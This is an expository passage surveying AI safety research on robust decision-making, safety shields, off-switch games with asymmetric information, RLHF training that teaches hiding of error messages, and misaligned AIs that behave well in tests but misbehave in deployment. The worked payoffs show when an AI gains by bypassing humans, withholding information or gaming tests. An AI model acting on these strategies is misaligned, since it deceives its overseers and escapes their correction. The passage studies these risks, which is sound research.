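In practice, one unknown often affects transitions in many states. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) mentions medical models in which a patient's genetic background affects many transitions. A rectangular model would treat these transitions as separate unknowns, so seeing a patient's response to one drug would never help a doctor predict the response to another.

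Wang and Si study an environment whose transition probabilities are fixed permanently, without rectangularity. They measure performance by long-run average payoff per step. An agent is optimal in the worst case if, in every possible environment, its average shortfall relative to an agent that knew the environment from the start shrinks to zero. The guaranteed value is the best average payoff in the least favourable environment.

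Such a policy exists if, roughly, the agent can always recover from its mistakes. Otherwise there may be none. For example, if one wrong guess ended the hidden-bit game and forfeited all winnings, an agent could guarantee only n/2 over n rounds instead of n − ½. This makes the result less useful for safety, where the worst errors are often irreversible.

The long-run average also doesn't measure the total shortfall, which can grow without limit even as the average approaches the optimum. This can happen with ordinary learning algorithms because they keep experimenting. Wang and Si construct a policy that avoids this. It acts as if it were in the worst environment, tests whether the data fit that assumption, and starts learning only when they don't.

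### When the agent can't see the state

Garud Iyengar proved in 2005 that in an (s,a)-rectangular MDP with a finite number of steps or discounted payoffs, it makes no difference whether nature's choice is permanent. The agent can act optimally without remembering the past, so nature has no reason to change its choice on a later visit.

This is no longer true if the agent can't see the state. In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) give an (s,a)-rectangular example whose value is 66⅔ if nature chooses once and 65½ if it may choose again. *Stickiness* is their term for how permanent nature's choices are, which they illustrate with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, while wind changes the probability from one moment to the next. There are also cases in between, such as a city that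 tries out different positions for its drone monitors before settling on one.

A smaller example shows where the difference comes from. A sorting machine sends parcels to the left bin with unknown probability p and to the right bin otherwise. A robot looking for a parcel may open one bin and earns 1 if the parcel is there. A green light means the parcel went through the machine. A yellow light means the parcel is equally likely to have come from the machine or from a worker, who always uses the left bin. Each light is on half the time.

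If nature must fix p before the light comes on, the robot can guarantee a 62.5% chance of success, whatever p is. It opens the left bin when the light is yellow, and when the light is green it opens the left bin with probability ¼ and the right with probability ¾. If p may depend on the light, nature can choose p = ½ for green and p = 0 for yellow. The parcel is then equally likely to be in either bin, and the robot's chance of success is at most 50%.

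There is only one uncertain probability here, so the model is (s,a)-rectangular. The question is whether green and yellow belong to the same information set for nature. If the robot's designer wrongly assumes they do, the robot will use the policy above, which guarantees only 0.375 against a machine whose behaviour varies with the light, compared with 0.5 for opening a bin at random.

The order of play can matter even more. In another example from Bovy and colleagues, the agent chooses between two actions and nature chooses a probability p. If nature chooses first, the value is 150. If nature chooses after seeing the action, it sets p to 0.1 for one action and 0.9 for the other, and the value drops to 30.

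When the true model is one of a finite list and never changes, its identity can be represented more directly, as a hidden part of the state that stays constant. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to experts who disagree about how to model an endangered bird population, a case where methods that let the model change at each step would be too pessimistic. It looks for the policy that does best under the worst starting belief about which model is correct. The agent can then use its observations to rule out models, as *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) also describes. On small problems in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, computing a robust solution took about twice as long as solving each model separately when there were two models, and 65 times as long when there were four.

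### How the wrong environment distorts a safety claim

Suppose a regulator will approve the bit-guessing agent only if it can guarantee an average score of 1.2. The bit is a factory setting that never changes, so an agent that learns from its first guess meets that requirement. An analyst who uses the robust Bellman equation would conclude that no agent can guarantee more than 1, and the regulator would reject a safe design.

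The analyst might also recommend the wrong design. If the analyst assumes the environment can change the bit, random guessing looks better because it guarantees 1, while the learning policy guarantees only 0.5. But the bit is actually fixed, so random guessing scores 0.5 less than the learning policy. If the analyst also lets the environment see each guess, every policy scores 0, and the analysis can't help anyone choose between them. Parker and colleagues saw a similar effect when their game programs played worse after assuming an opponent that knew too much.

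The opposite mistake is to assume that the bit is fixed when an attacker can reset it between guesses. The learning agent's certificate then falsely guarantees 1.5, although the agent may earn only 0.5.

Giving the environment more information can never raise the calculated guarantee, so a modeller who is unsure can assume more information and still make a true claim. That assumption can make the guarantee weaker than necessary, so it makes sense to ask what could react to the agent. Wang and colleagues recommend a history-dependent environment when other parties adapt to the agent, as rival bidders do in advertising auctions, or when the model leaves out a hidden variable. In the second case nothing reacts to the agent, but past events carry information about the hidden variable, so the environment looks history-dependent to the agent.

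### Safety rules need a shared safe action

Worst-case models can also help block dangerous actions while a system is running. A *shield* is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and allows only those it can show to be safe. The shield usually doesn't have access to the true state either, so the same-choice rule applies to it.

Let C be the set of acceptable states, and let Safe(s) be the set of actions that are certain to lead from state s to a state in C. A rule that keeps the system in C for one step exists if and only if, for every information set I that can arise,

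the intersection of Safe(s) over all s in I is not empty.

The proof is short. If the states in I share a safe action, the rule can choose it. Conversely, any rule must make the same choice throughout I, so its action has to be safe in every state in I. Randomising doesn't help, because every action the rule might take would have to meet the same condition.

Suppose an aircraft is close to one edge of a taxiway and its camera image doesn't show which one. The only safe action is to steer right at the left edge and left at the right edge. Each state has a safe action, but no rule based on the camera image alone is safe in both. Checking that every pair of states shares a safe action isn't enough to guarantee a safe rule, either. If the safe actions in three indistinguishable states are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}, every pair shares a safe action, but no action is safe in all three.

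Better sensors split information sets into smaller ones, which can make it easier, and never harder, to find an action that is safe throughout a set. Discarding information has the opposite effect. Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, prove that if the software between an AI agent and its tools merges different histories into one, a system that could be certified as safe may no longer be certifiable, even if the merged model still includes every action the AI might propose.

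To stay safe for longer, the chosen action must also lead to information sets from which the system can remain safe. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) build shields this way in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Their shield tracks the *belief support*, the set of states the system could be in given its past actions and observations. After each action, it computes which states could follow and removes those that don't fit the new observation. It allows an action only if some policy can avoid the bad states forever from every belief support that could result.

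Building this shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. For a rule that only requires avoiding bad states, the guarantee holds even if the model includes some transitions that can't happen. The guarantee is lost if the model omits a transition that can happen. In the experiments, an agent that received the belief support as extra information but had no shield still made unsafe choices.

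A shield that treats every possible state as equally serious can be useless. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tested such a shield on an aircraft taxiing problem with 16 states and a camera system that often misjudges the aircraft's position. The shield could not guarantee safety from any belief support, so it blocked almost every run from the start.

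Their own shield allows an action if the probability that it is safe stays above a threshold. They estimate the camera system's error rates from data, so each rate is known only to within an interval, and the shield considers every belief that fits these intervals. Suppose the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The system then receives an observation that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. In the worst case, the new probability of state 1 is

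0.4 · 0.7 / (0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · 0.4) ≈ 0.54.

In the best case it is about 0.87. With a threshold of 0.6, the shield blocks an action that is safe only in state 1.

Scarbro and Mangal also let the error rates vary within their intervals from one step to the next. This makes the shield stricter than necessary if the true rates are constant, but it extends the guarantee to changing rates and means the shield doesn't have to reanalyse the whole history at each step. In the tests, they searched for the most harmful error rates and kept them constant throughout each run. They compared the shield with a simpler one that uses a single estimate of each rate, and set both to minimise failures.

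| Problem and shield | Failed | Stuck with no permitted action | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, single estimate | 37.5% | 14% | 48.5% |
| Taxiing, intervals | 27% | 34.5% | 38.5% |
| Obstacle course, single estimate | 12% | 56% | 32% |
| Obstacle course, intervals | 8% | 78% | 14% |

The interval shield had fewer failures but finished fewer runs safely, because it got stuck more often. Each figure comes from 200 runs, so the difference in failures on the obstacle course could be due to chance. Whether the stricter shield is better depends on what happens when the system gets stuck. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop and wait for help, but a system that has to keep acting may not be able to.

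The formal guarantee also weakens as runs get longer. In the taxiing problem, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least the threshold raised to the power H, provided the true error rates lie within the intervals and the shield always has an action to allow. Even a threshold of 0.95, the strictest tested, guarantees only about a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps.

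## Shutdown and oversight when human and AI see different things

A shield that finds no safe action can stop the system and let a person decide what to do. That helps only if the person knows enough to decide, and the AI may have seen things that she hasn't. Researchers study this problem with the *off-switch game*, in which an AI decides whether to let a human stop it. In the original version, the human knows everything the AI knows, and an AI that serves a rational human has no reason to avoid shutdown. This result no longer holds when each side has information that the other lacks.

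### The original game

A system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which an AI would leave the switch alone anyway. In their model a robot can take some action whose value to the human is U. The human knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot has three options:

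- act at once, which bypasses the human and yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Both receive the same payoff. A rational human allows the action when U is positive, so the robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This is never negative, for the same reason that a perfect diagnosis never harmed the doctor's prospects. The robot is right to count on the human because she knows U, whereas the planner in that example was wrong to count on the diagnosis. Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Then acting at once yields 4 on average, and waiting yields 8 on average.

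The result requires that the robot be uncertain about U and that the human's choice depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off. If the robot were certain of U, it would gain nothing by waiting and would lose whenever she made a mistake. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever U is, waiting yields 8 − 12ε in the example, so the robot should wait only if ε is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

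Developers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing actions to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uncertainty worsened the robot's choices more when it had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a stage in which the human first tells the robot something about her preferences. It similarly concludes that when the human is only partly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

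In all these models, the robot has no information that the human lacks, unlike an AI agent that has read thousands of files on its user's behalf.

### Deleting files with half the facts each

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a state is drawn at random, and the human and the AI each receive an observation. The AI then acts, waits or switches itself off. If it waits, the human decides whether it acts or is switched off. Both know the rules and receive the same payoff, so they form a team in Marschak and Radner's sense.

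In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI has code for the job that is either legacy or modern, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it yields 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

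Suppose the AI always waits. The human can't tell which code it has, so on version 1.0 she expects an average of −1 and refuses. On version 2.0 she expects 2 and agrees. The code runs in the two cases on the bottom row, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The AI has nine strategies and the human has four, which makes 36 pairs. In the best pair, the AI runs legacy code without asking but waits if the code is modern, and the human answers as before. The code now also runs in the case worth 3, so the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

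| What the human and AI do | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| AI always waits | 1 |
| AI runs legacy code alone and asks about modern code | 7/4 |
| Both know the version and the code type | 2 |

The AI runs legacy code without asking the human because her answers about it are wrong. She refuses it on version 1.0, where it would work, and allows it on version 2.0, where it fails. Asking therefore yields −½ on average, while running the code without asking yields 1. The AI does ask about modern code, because her answers there are right and asking yields 2½ on average, compared with 0 for running the code without asking.

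Achieving the pooled value of 2 requires running legacy code only on version 1.0 and modern code only on version 2.0, which neither side can do. A developer who assumed that the human could see the code type would calculate that value and conclude that the AI can always wait without loss. But an AI that maximised the shared payoff would bypass the human half the time, and one that always waited would get only half the payoff the developer expected.

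How worrying this is depends on what bypassing the human involves. In the game, running a routine script without asking and disabling an off switch are the same move, so the result covers harmless independence as well as resistance to shutdown. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff may leave out some of what the human cares about. An AI that avoids shutdown to maximise that payoff could act against her real preferences.

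### When one side's observations are redundant

The original result survives in a more general form. The AI's observation is *redundant* if it adds nothing about the state to what the human has seen:

P(AI's observation | state, human's observation) = P(AI's observation | human's observation).

Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI's observation is redundant given the human's, some best pair of strategies has the AI always wait. If the human's observation is redundant given the AI's, some best pair has the AI never wait. Both results hold even if neither side knows the whole state. For example, a human who has read a full log can always make the decision for an AI that has read only a summary of it.

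To see why, suppose we replace the AI's noisy copy of the human's observation with an exact one. This can't make the team worse off. The human can now work out what the AI would do in each case and bring about the same result herself while the AI waits. An AI that always waits doesn't use its observation, so the same strategies do just as well with the noisy copy.

Access to all of a user's files and messages may not be enough for an AI to meet the condition for never waiting, because her private information also includes her preferences. In the original game, waiting is worthwhile because she knows her preferences and the AI is uncertain about them.

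### A better-informed human and an AI that waits less

Between these two extremes, Garber and colleagues show that an AI may wait less as the human learns more, though one might expect the opposite. In their second example, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the code is type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
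| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only the first digit of the version number. She refuses on version 1 because the four possible payoffs average −¾, and she agrees on version 2. The AI does best by waiting with either type of code, and the average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If she sees the whole number, she can refuse on 1.0 and agree on 1.1 and 2.0. The AI's best policy is then to run code A without asking and wait for her answer only with code B. The code runs in every case except the one worth −5, for an average of 8/6 = 4/3. If the AI always waited, the average would be 7/6. The human's new knowledge is most useful for code B, where the payoffs for the two versions she can now tell apart differ by 8. With code A, waiting would only lose the payoff of 1 on version 1.0, where she would refuse.

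Taking information away from the AI can also make it wait for the human less often. In another example, an AI offers to fix the bugs in a program and can see whether there are few, some or many. Its best policy is to ask first unless there are many. If it can't tell "some" from "many", its best policy is to fix the bugs without asking in both cases, and the average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3. A developer who withheld information from an AI to make it more deferential could therefore make it less deferential.

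The best achievable payoff, by contrast, never falls when observations become more informative. Garber and colleagues call adding noise to observations *garbling*. One information structure is more informative than another if we can turn the first into the second by adding noise to each side's observation, either separately or using a shared random draw. Using an earlier theorem by Ehud Lehrer, Dinah Rosenberg and Eran Shmaya, they show that a structure is more informative in this sense exactly when its best payoff is at least as high in every such game.

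The noise must not combine the two sides' observations. Suppose the human and the AI each see one of two random bits, and acting is worth 2 if the bits differ and −1 if they match. Their best expected payoff is ¾. If the human instead saw only whether the bits differ, and the AI saw nothing, the two would have less information in total but could reach 1, because the human would now have some of the AI's information.

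### Messages, and humans who ignore what a request reveals

Waiting in the file-deletion game also works as a signal, because it lets the human infer that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues add a round in which each side can send one message without a payoff penalty before the AI acts, so the AI can share information by message instead. Allowing more possible messages never lowers the best payoff. If the AI can report its whole observation, some best pair of strategies has it always wait, while if the human can report all of hers, some best pair has the AI never wait.

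Limited communication can have the opposite effect. In one example, the AI can make three possible observations, and always waiting is optimal without messages. If the AI can send one of two messages, one optimal pair of human and AI policies has it wait only after two of the observations, whose combined probability can be arbitrarily small. A pair in which the AI always waits does equally well, but a small change to the payoffs makes sometimes acting alone strictly better. In another game, letting the human send one yes-or-no message raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.3, and the AI waits in 40% of cases instead of 20%.

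These results assume that the human works out what the AI's behaviour implies. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who decides from her own observation alone. Such a human can do worse when she learns more, as in this game with six equally likely cases.

| | AI sees A | AI sees B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Row 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she sees the row, she agrees only in row 1, because row 2 has an average of −½. The AI always waits, and they earn ⅓. If she sees only whether the row is 3, she agrees in rows 1 and 2, which together average ¼. The AI can then wait when it sees A and switch itself off when it sees B, which yields ½. A human who knew the AI's strategy could earn ½ in the first case too, because she would know that the AI makes requests only when it sees A and would agree in row 2. The AI might therefore gain by hiding the row from a human who ignores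 what its requests reveal.

The main examples don't depend on her making such inferences. In both file-deletion games, her best answers are the ones she would give from her own observation alone, and the AI still bypasses her for some code. The results do depend on the assumptions that asking her doesn't lower the payoff, that the game has only one round, and that she and the AI share the same payoff.

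### Hiding information from the human for her benefit

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a broader class of games that can have many steps. The human and AI share a reward, but only the human knows exactly what it is. An AI action *interferes* with the human's observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give her a more informative observation.

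An AI with the human's own goals can still gain from interfering with what the human sees. In one example, a human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Only the AI knows which versions work with her other software, and all it can do is remove entries from the list. If one of four versions works, she will choose it a quarter of the time from the full list, but every time if the AI removes the other three.

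The AI interferes here because it has private information and no better way to share it. Emmons and colleagues prove that an AI with no private information never needs to interfere if the human plays her best strategy. The same holds if the AI can tell her everything it has seen without penalty.

Emmons and colleagues also define interference for whole policies. Under this definition, removing entries from the list is not interference if the human knows that the AI removes exactly the versions that don't work, because the shortened list then gives her more information about compatibility than the full one. Every game has a best pair of strategies in which the AI's policy doesn't interfere in this second sense. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. If she doesn't know the policy, a shortened list could easily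 mislead her.

Two other motives depend on how the human chooses. One is to learn her preferences. Suppose she strongly prefers either computers with graphics chips or computers without them, and the AI needs to know which. If neither available computer has a graphics chip, the AI learns nothing useful from her choice, so it makes one computer appear to have a chip and watches which she picks. This helps if she always picks the option with the best immediate result, but it isn't necessary if she and the AI can communicate freely.

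The other motive is to prevent mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use a common model of human error in which people choose the better option more reliably when more is at stake. In their example, one of two settings for a command is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary gives only the better setting. With the summary, the human chooses between expected values of 4 and 0 and earns 3.93 on average. With the manual, she earns 3.86, because when she sees that only 1 is at stake she chooses the worse setting 27% of the time, compared with 2% when she reads the summary.

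This last result depends heavily on the model of error, which assumes that someone who knows the stakes are low will often pick the worse setting even though she knows which is better. Real people may find the manual harder to read, which would be a different reason to prefer the summary.

Emmons and colleagues simulated a human choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human saw the first number for every product, and the AI saw the second for some of them. The AI could hide products from her but couldn't tell her anything. When the human chose almost at random, the AI did best to hide four of the five. For example, if the AI sees the second number for two products, leaving only the most promising product raises the average value from 1 to about 1.21. As the human became more rational, hiding too many products wasted her own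 information about them. An AI with no private information only lowered the payoff by hiding products, and the more the AI knew, the more it gained from hiding them.

### Training on feedback from people who see only part of what happened

An AI that maximises the shared payoff may also reveal its own failures. In another example from Emmons and colleagues, an installation succeeds half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment worth 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, her best choice is not to run the experiment, which earns 0. With a log, she can run it only when the installation succeeded, which earns ½ on average, so the AI turns logging on.

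Developers often instead train AI systems on human judgments of the systems' work. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of attempts at a task, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the AI learns to maximise that function. If two attempts look the same to a person, she has to rate them the same, which is the same-choice rule applied to feedback. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that the AI then learns to maximise how good its work looks to the person judging it.

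Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error message −5, a failure with a hidden error message −6, and doing nothing 0. Installation succeeds half the time, and a success looks the same whether or not the AI has hidden error messages. When the human sees an empty log, she assigns probability h to a hidden failure and 1 − h to the AI having done nothing.

| AI's policy | True average | How it looks to the human |
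|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 2 | 5 − 3h |

The AI learns to hide errors whenever h is below 5/6. If the human knew that it always tried to install, she would set h to 1 and would not overrate hiding errors. Lang and colleagues note that a human who knew the AI's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would give accurate feedback on average. This result, like the theorem about interference, depends on the human knowing the AI's policy, which people who rate an AI during training usually don't.

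Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing the trained policy with the truly best one. In *deceptive inflation*, the trained policy looks better than the best one and makes the human overestimate its results more. In *overjustification*, the trained policy makes the human underestimate its results less, but in doing so gets worse results. For example, an AI might fill the screen with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work.

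They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, training leads to at least one of these failures whenever the trained policy isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't also get the best ratings. The trained policy then looks better than the truly best one but is actually worse, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be larger. That gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the trained policy must have a higher average overestimate, a lower average underestimate, or both.

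Developers could try to correct for what the human can't see. In simulations of four cases, the standard method never found the best policy, while a method given the simulated human's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. Even a perfect model of the human's beliefs may not be enough, because her feedback reveals only an average value for outcomes that look the same to her. For example, a reward function that greatly overvalues success with error messages hidden, and undervalues success with them visible, can fit all her choices. If no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the model of her beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward.

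### Rewarding the AI for waiting

Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) replies to Garber and colleagues by changing what the AI maximises. The AI's utility is a weighted sum of five parts: waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The first part is 1 if the AI waits and −1 if it doesn't, and its weight is so large that the other parts can never make up for not waiting.

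The AI therefore always waits, whatever either side has observed and however irrational the human is. This doesn't contradict Garber and colleagues' result, because their AI cares only about the shared payoff. In the file-deletion game, Nayebi's AI and the human would earn 1 instead of 7/4 if the AI couldn't communicate. But Nayebi also lets the AI send truthful messages, so if it reports the code type and the human understands, she can make the right decision every time and they earn 2.

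Waiting alone doesn't guarantee a good result, since a careless human might approve a harmful action. Nayebi proves that the average task payoff is at least zero under two further assumptions. One is that the human always switches the AI off when its action looks worse than shutdown, given everything she has seen, including the AI's message. The other is that shutdown itself isn't harmful on average. The first assumption is demanding because she must draw the right conclusions from the AI's behaviour.

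Nayebi also shows that if training only approximates these utilities, the probability of a violation is at most a constant times the size of the errors. So the guarantee depends on whether developers can train an AI to have these utilities, including in situations that training didn't cover.

### Private information on both sides and a price for asking

In the games so far, the AI can ask without penalty. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking and gives each side a different kind of private information. For example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. The robot can sense whether the shelf is damaged, which its operator can't see. The operator knows how much she cares about safety compared with speed, which the robot doesn't know.

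Suppose an operator would want to stop a robot's grasp if it were dangerous. The grasp is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if the shelf is damaged. She thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the shelf is damaged, so she expects a payoff of 0.7 · 430 − 0.3 · 840 = 49 and would let the robot go ahead. Asking reduces the payoff by 100.

If she treats a request as a sign of danger, the robot should ask only when the shelf is damaged, and she should then stop it. This policy is worthwhile if the robot thinks the probability that she is an operator who would want to stop it is above 100/840, or about 0.12. Her own estimate of the danger doesn't affect this threshold. But if she ignores what a request reveals, like the human in Garber and colleagues' variant, she steps in only if her estimate of the danger is above about 0.34. If her estimate is 0.3, she doesn't step in, so the robot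 has no reason to ask and carries out a grasp it knows to be harmful.

Tong shows that repeated rounds can correct this. The operator may learn from the results, and in this example one grasp from a damaged shelf is enough, because even the mildest possible result raises her estimate to 0.46. Alternatively, the robot can ask even though she will ignore the first request, so that she knows about the danger from the next round on. Neither method prevents the first harmful grasp, so they help little when even one accident is unacceptable.

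Always waiting, as Nayebi's AI does, would not by itself solve the operator's problem, because the operator learns nothing from the request when a robot asks before every grasp. The table shows the average payoff for an operator who would want to stop a dangerous grasp.

| Robot's behaviour | Operator's response | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | None possible | 49 |
| Always asks, without a report | Lets every grasp go ahead | −51 |
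| Always asks and reports the shelf's condition | Stops dangerous grasps | 201 |
| Asks only when the shelf is damaged | Understands the request and stops the grasp | 271 |

The last option has the highest payoff because the robot asks less often, but it works only if the operator knows the robot's rule. If she might not, it is safer for the robot to report what it has seen, even though this lowers the payoff by 70 a round.

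## Whether an AI can tell a test from real use

An operator can't supervise everything an AI does, so developers test AI systems before release and expect them to behave the same way afterwards. That expectation is wrong if an AI behaves well in tests and badly in real use. An AI can follow this strategy only if tests and real use belong to different information sets.

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily switched the cars to a cleaner mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that a machine can behave differently when tested without having desires or understanding. If the software had been unable to recognise a test, each car would have had to run in the same mode during tests and on the road.

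### A signal that is right most of the time

Suppose nine in ten runs of an AI are tests. The AI gains 5 if it misbehaves in real use, loses 1 if it misbehaves in a test, and gets 0 if it behaves well. If it can't tell tests from real use, its average payoff from misbehaving is 0.1 · 5 − 0.9 · 1 = −0.4, so it behaves well.

Now suppose the AI receives a signal, "test" or "real use", that is right with probability q in both cases. If it misbehaves only when the signal is "real use", its average payoff is

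0.1 · q · 5 − 0.9 · (1 − q) · 1 = 1.4q − 0.9.

This is positive once q exceeds 9/14, or about 0.64. At that threshold, a run with the signal "real use" has a one in six chance of being real. The AI misbehaves even though it is probably in a test, because it stands to gain five times as much as it could lose.

A larger share of tests raises the threshold for q. If 99 in 100 runs are tests, q has to exceed about 0.95 for the AI to misbehave. If tests make up less than five sixths of all runs, the AI misbehaves even without a signal. A popular AI system has far more real users than tests, so the example seems to favor the developer. But the AI may lose much more than 1 by failing a test, because the developer may then decide not to release it.

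### Many tests in one information set

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) derives the penalty for misbehaving in a test instead of assuming it. In the model, a developer runs n tests and then decides whether to deploy an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. A misaligned AI gets R if it misbehaves in deployment, −1 if it behaves well there, and 0 if the developer doesn't deploy it. A test affects its payoff only through the developer's decision.

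If the AI knows which run is real, it behaves well in every test and misbehaves afterwards, so the tests are worthless. To prevent this, the developer can start every run from the same memory and make the tests look like the real task. All n + 1 runs then belong to one information set, which the AI meets again and again, like the absent-minded driver at his exits. It has to behave well with the same probability g in each run. If the developer deploys only an AI that passes every test, a misaligned AI's average payoff is

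gⁿ · [R(1 − g) − g].

The first factor is its chance of passing, and the second is what it can expect once deployed. Always misbehaving means it never gets deployed, and always behaving well means a payoff of −1. The best choice lies in between, at

g = n/(n + 1) · R/(R + 1).

With R = 5, as in the first example, the results are as follows.

| Number of tests | Probability of behaving well in each run | Chance of passing every test |
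|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 24% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 7.5% |
| 20 | 0.79 | 1% |

The tests therefore help in two ways. They catch most misaligned AIs, which Chen and colleagues call the *screening effect*. They also make a misaligned AI that gets through behave well some of the time in deployment, because it can't tell that the tests are over, which is the *disciplining effect*. After nine tests, such an AI still behaves well three times in four.

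The AI behaves well with a probability of at most 5/6, because above that deployment would give it a negative payoff on average. Its chance of passing every test therefore approaches zero as the number of tests grows. But if the AI would rather behave well in deployment than not be deployed, and values behaving well at 1 and misbehaving at 5, it always behaves well once there are at least four tests.

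Whether the developer should try to catch misaligned AIs or to discipline them depends on how the harm from misbehaviour compares with the benefit from good behaviour. If the harm is ten times the benefit, deploying a misaligned AI is worthwhile only if it behaves well at least 91% of the time, which is more than this AI would accept. But if the two are equal, an AI that behaves well 5/6 of the time is worth deploying. With many tests, the developer can get close to that rate by deploying any AI that behaves well in just under 5/6 of the tests.

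This works only if the developer can commit to the rule in advance. Otherwise, the developer would also deploy a misaligned AI that behaved somewhat worse, as long as deployment was still worthwhile, and an AI that expected this would have no reason to behave so well. Chen and colleagues show that, with enough tests, a developer who can't commit can still do as well as if it deployed only aligned AIs, but no better.

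### Testing an AI that remembers

A developer can also keep an AI with perfect recall uncertain by drawing the number of tests at random. Suppose every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely. A misaligned AI then does best to misbehave in the first run, and it succeeds only if the number is 0, which happens one time in a hundred.

The developer must release the AI untested if the draw is 0, but a developer who thinks the AI is probably misaligned would refuse. The same problem arises after 99 tests, because the AI then knows that the next run is real. Chen and colleagues prove that if the developer can't commit to following the draw, testing an AI with perfect recall leaves the developer no better off than if it had decided on its initial suspicions alone.

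Removing an AI's memory of earlier tests can therefore make testing informative when nothing else in the model does. Chen and colleagues also warn that repeatedly simulating a system with an altered memory might wrong it if AI systems turn out to have welfare.

### How much a passed test proves

Kovařík and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a coding assistant that a company considers equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. The company runs 1,000 tests and, if none reveals insecure code, uses the assistant 10,000 times. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in a random 1% of cases, the odds that the assistant was misaligned after passing all 1,000 tests would be less than 1 in 20,000.

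Suppose instead that a misaligned assistant can't recognise tests but chooses its rate of misbehaviour to get as much insecure code as possible into use. It neither gains nor loses by writing secure code. Its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, it has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it writes insecure code about 10 times in 10,000 uses. By Bayes' rule, a perfect record now lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50% to 27%.

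Running more tests would reduce the harm this assistant does but wouldn't catch it much more often, because it would misbehave less to compensate. In Chen and colleagues' model, more tests catch more misaligned AIs, because those AIs lose by behaving well in deployment and so won't reduce their misbehaviour below a certain rate. Both models assume that the evaluator notices every bad action in a test. Kovařík and colleagues point out that if the evaluator can miss some, an AI could choose harmful actions that look harmless, and no number of tests would expose them.

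Real tests rarely look exactly like real use, so Chen and colleagues also let the AI receive signals about which one it is in. They prove that enough tests will still almost certainly expose a misaligned AI, provided every signal it can receive has at least some minimum probability of appearing in a test. The AI must misbehave after at least one signal for deployment to be worth anything to it, and that signal will keep appearing in tests. But the number of tests needed can be very large. If the signal appears in one test in 10,000, an AI that misbehaves only after that signal has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests.

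The guarantee fails if some signal appears only in real use. Kovařík and colleagues discuss an AI that in each run sees either nothing informative or conclusive evidence of whether it is in a test or in real use. If real use is likely enough to provide such evidence, the AI can do best by behaving well until it knows it is in real use. It then passes every test, however many are run. If tests often provide such evidence but real use doesn't, the AI's best opportunity to misbehave is when it sees nothing informative. Some tests will look like that too, so running more tests can catch it.

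### Measuring whether language models recognise tests

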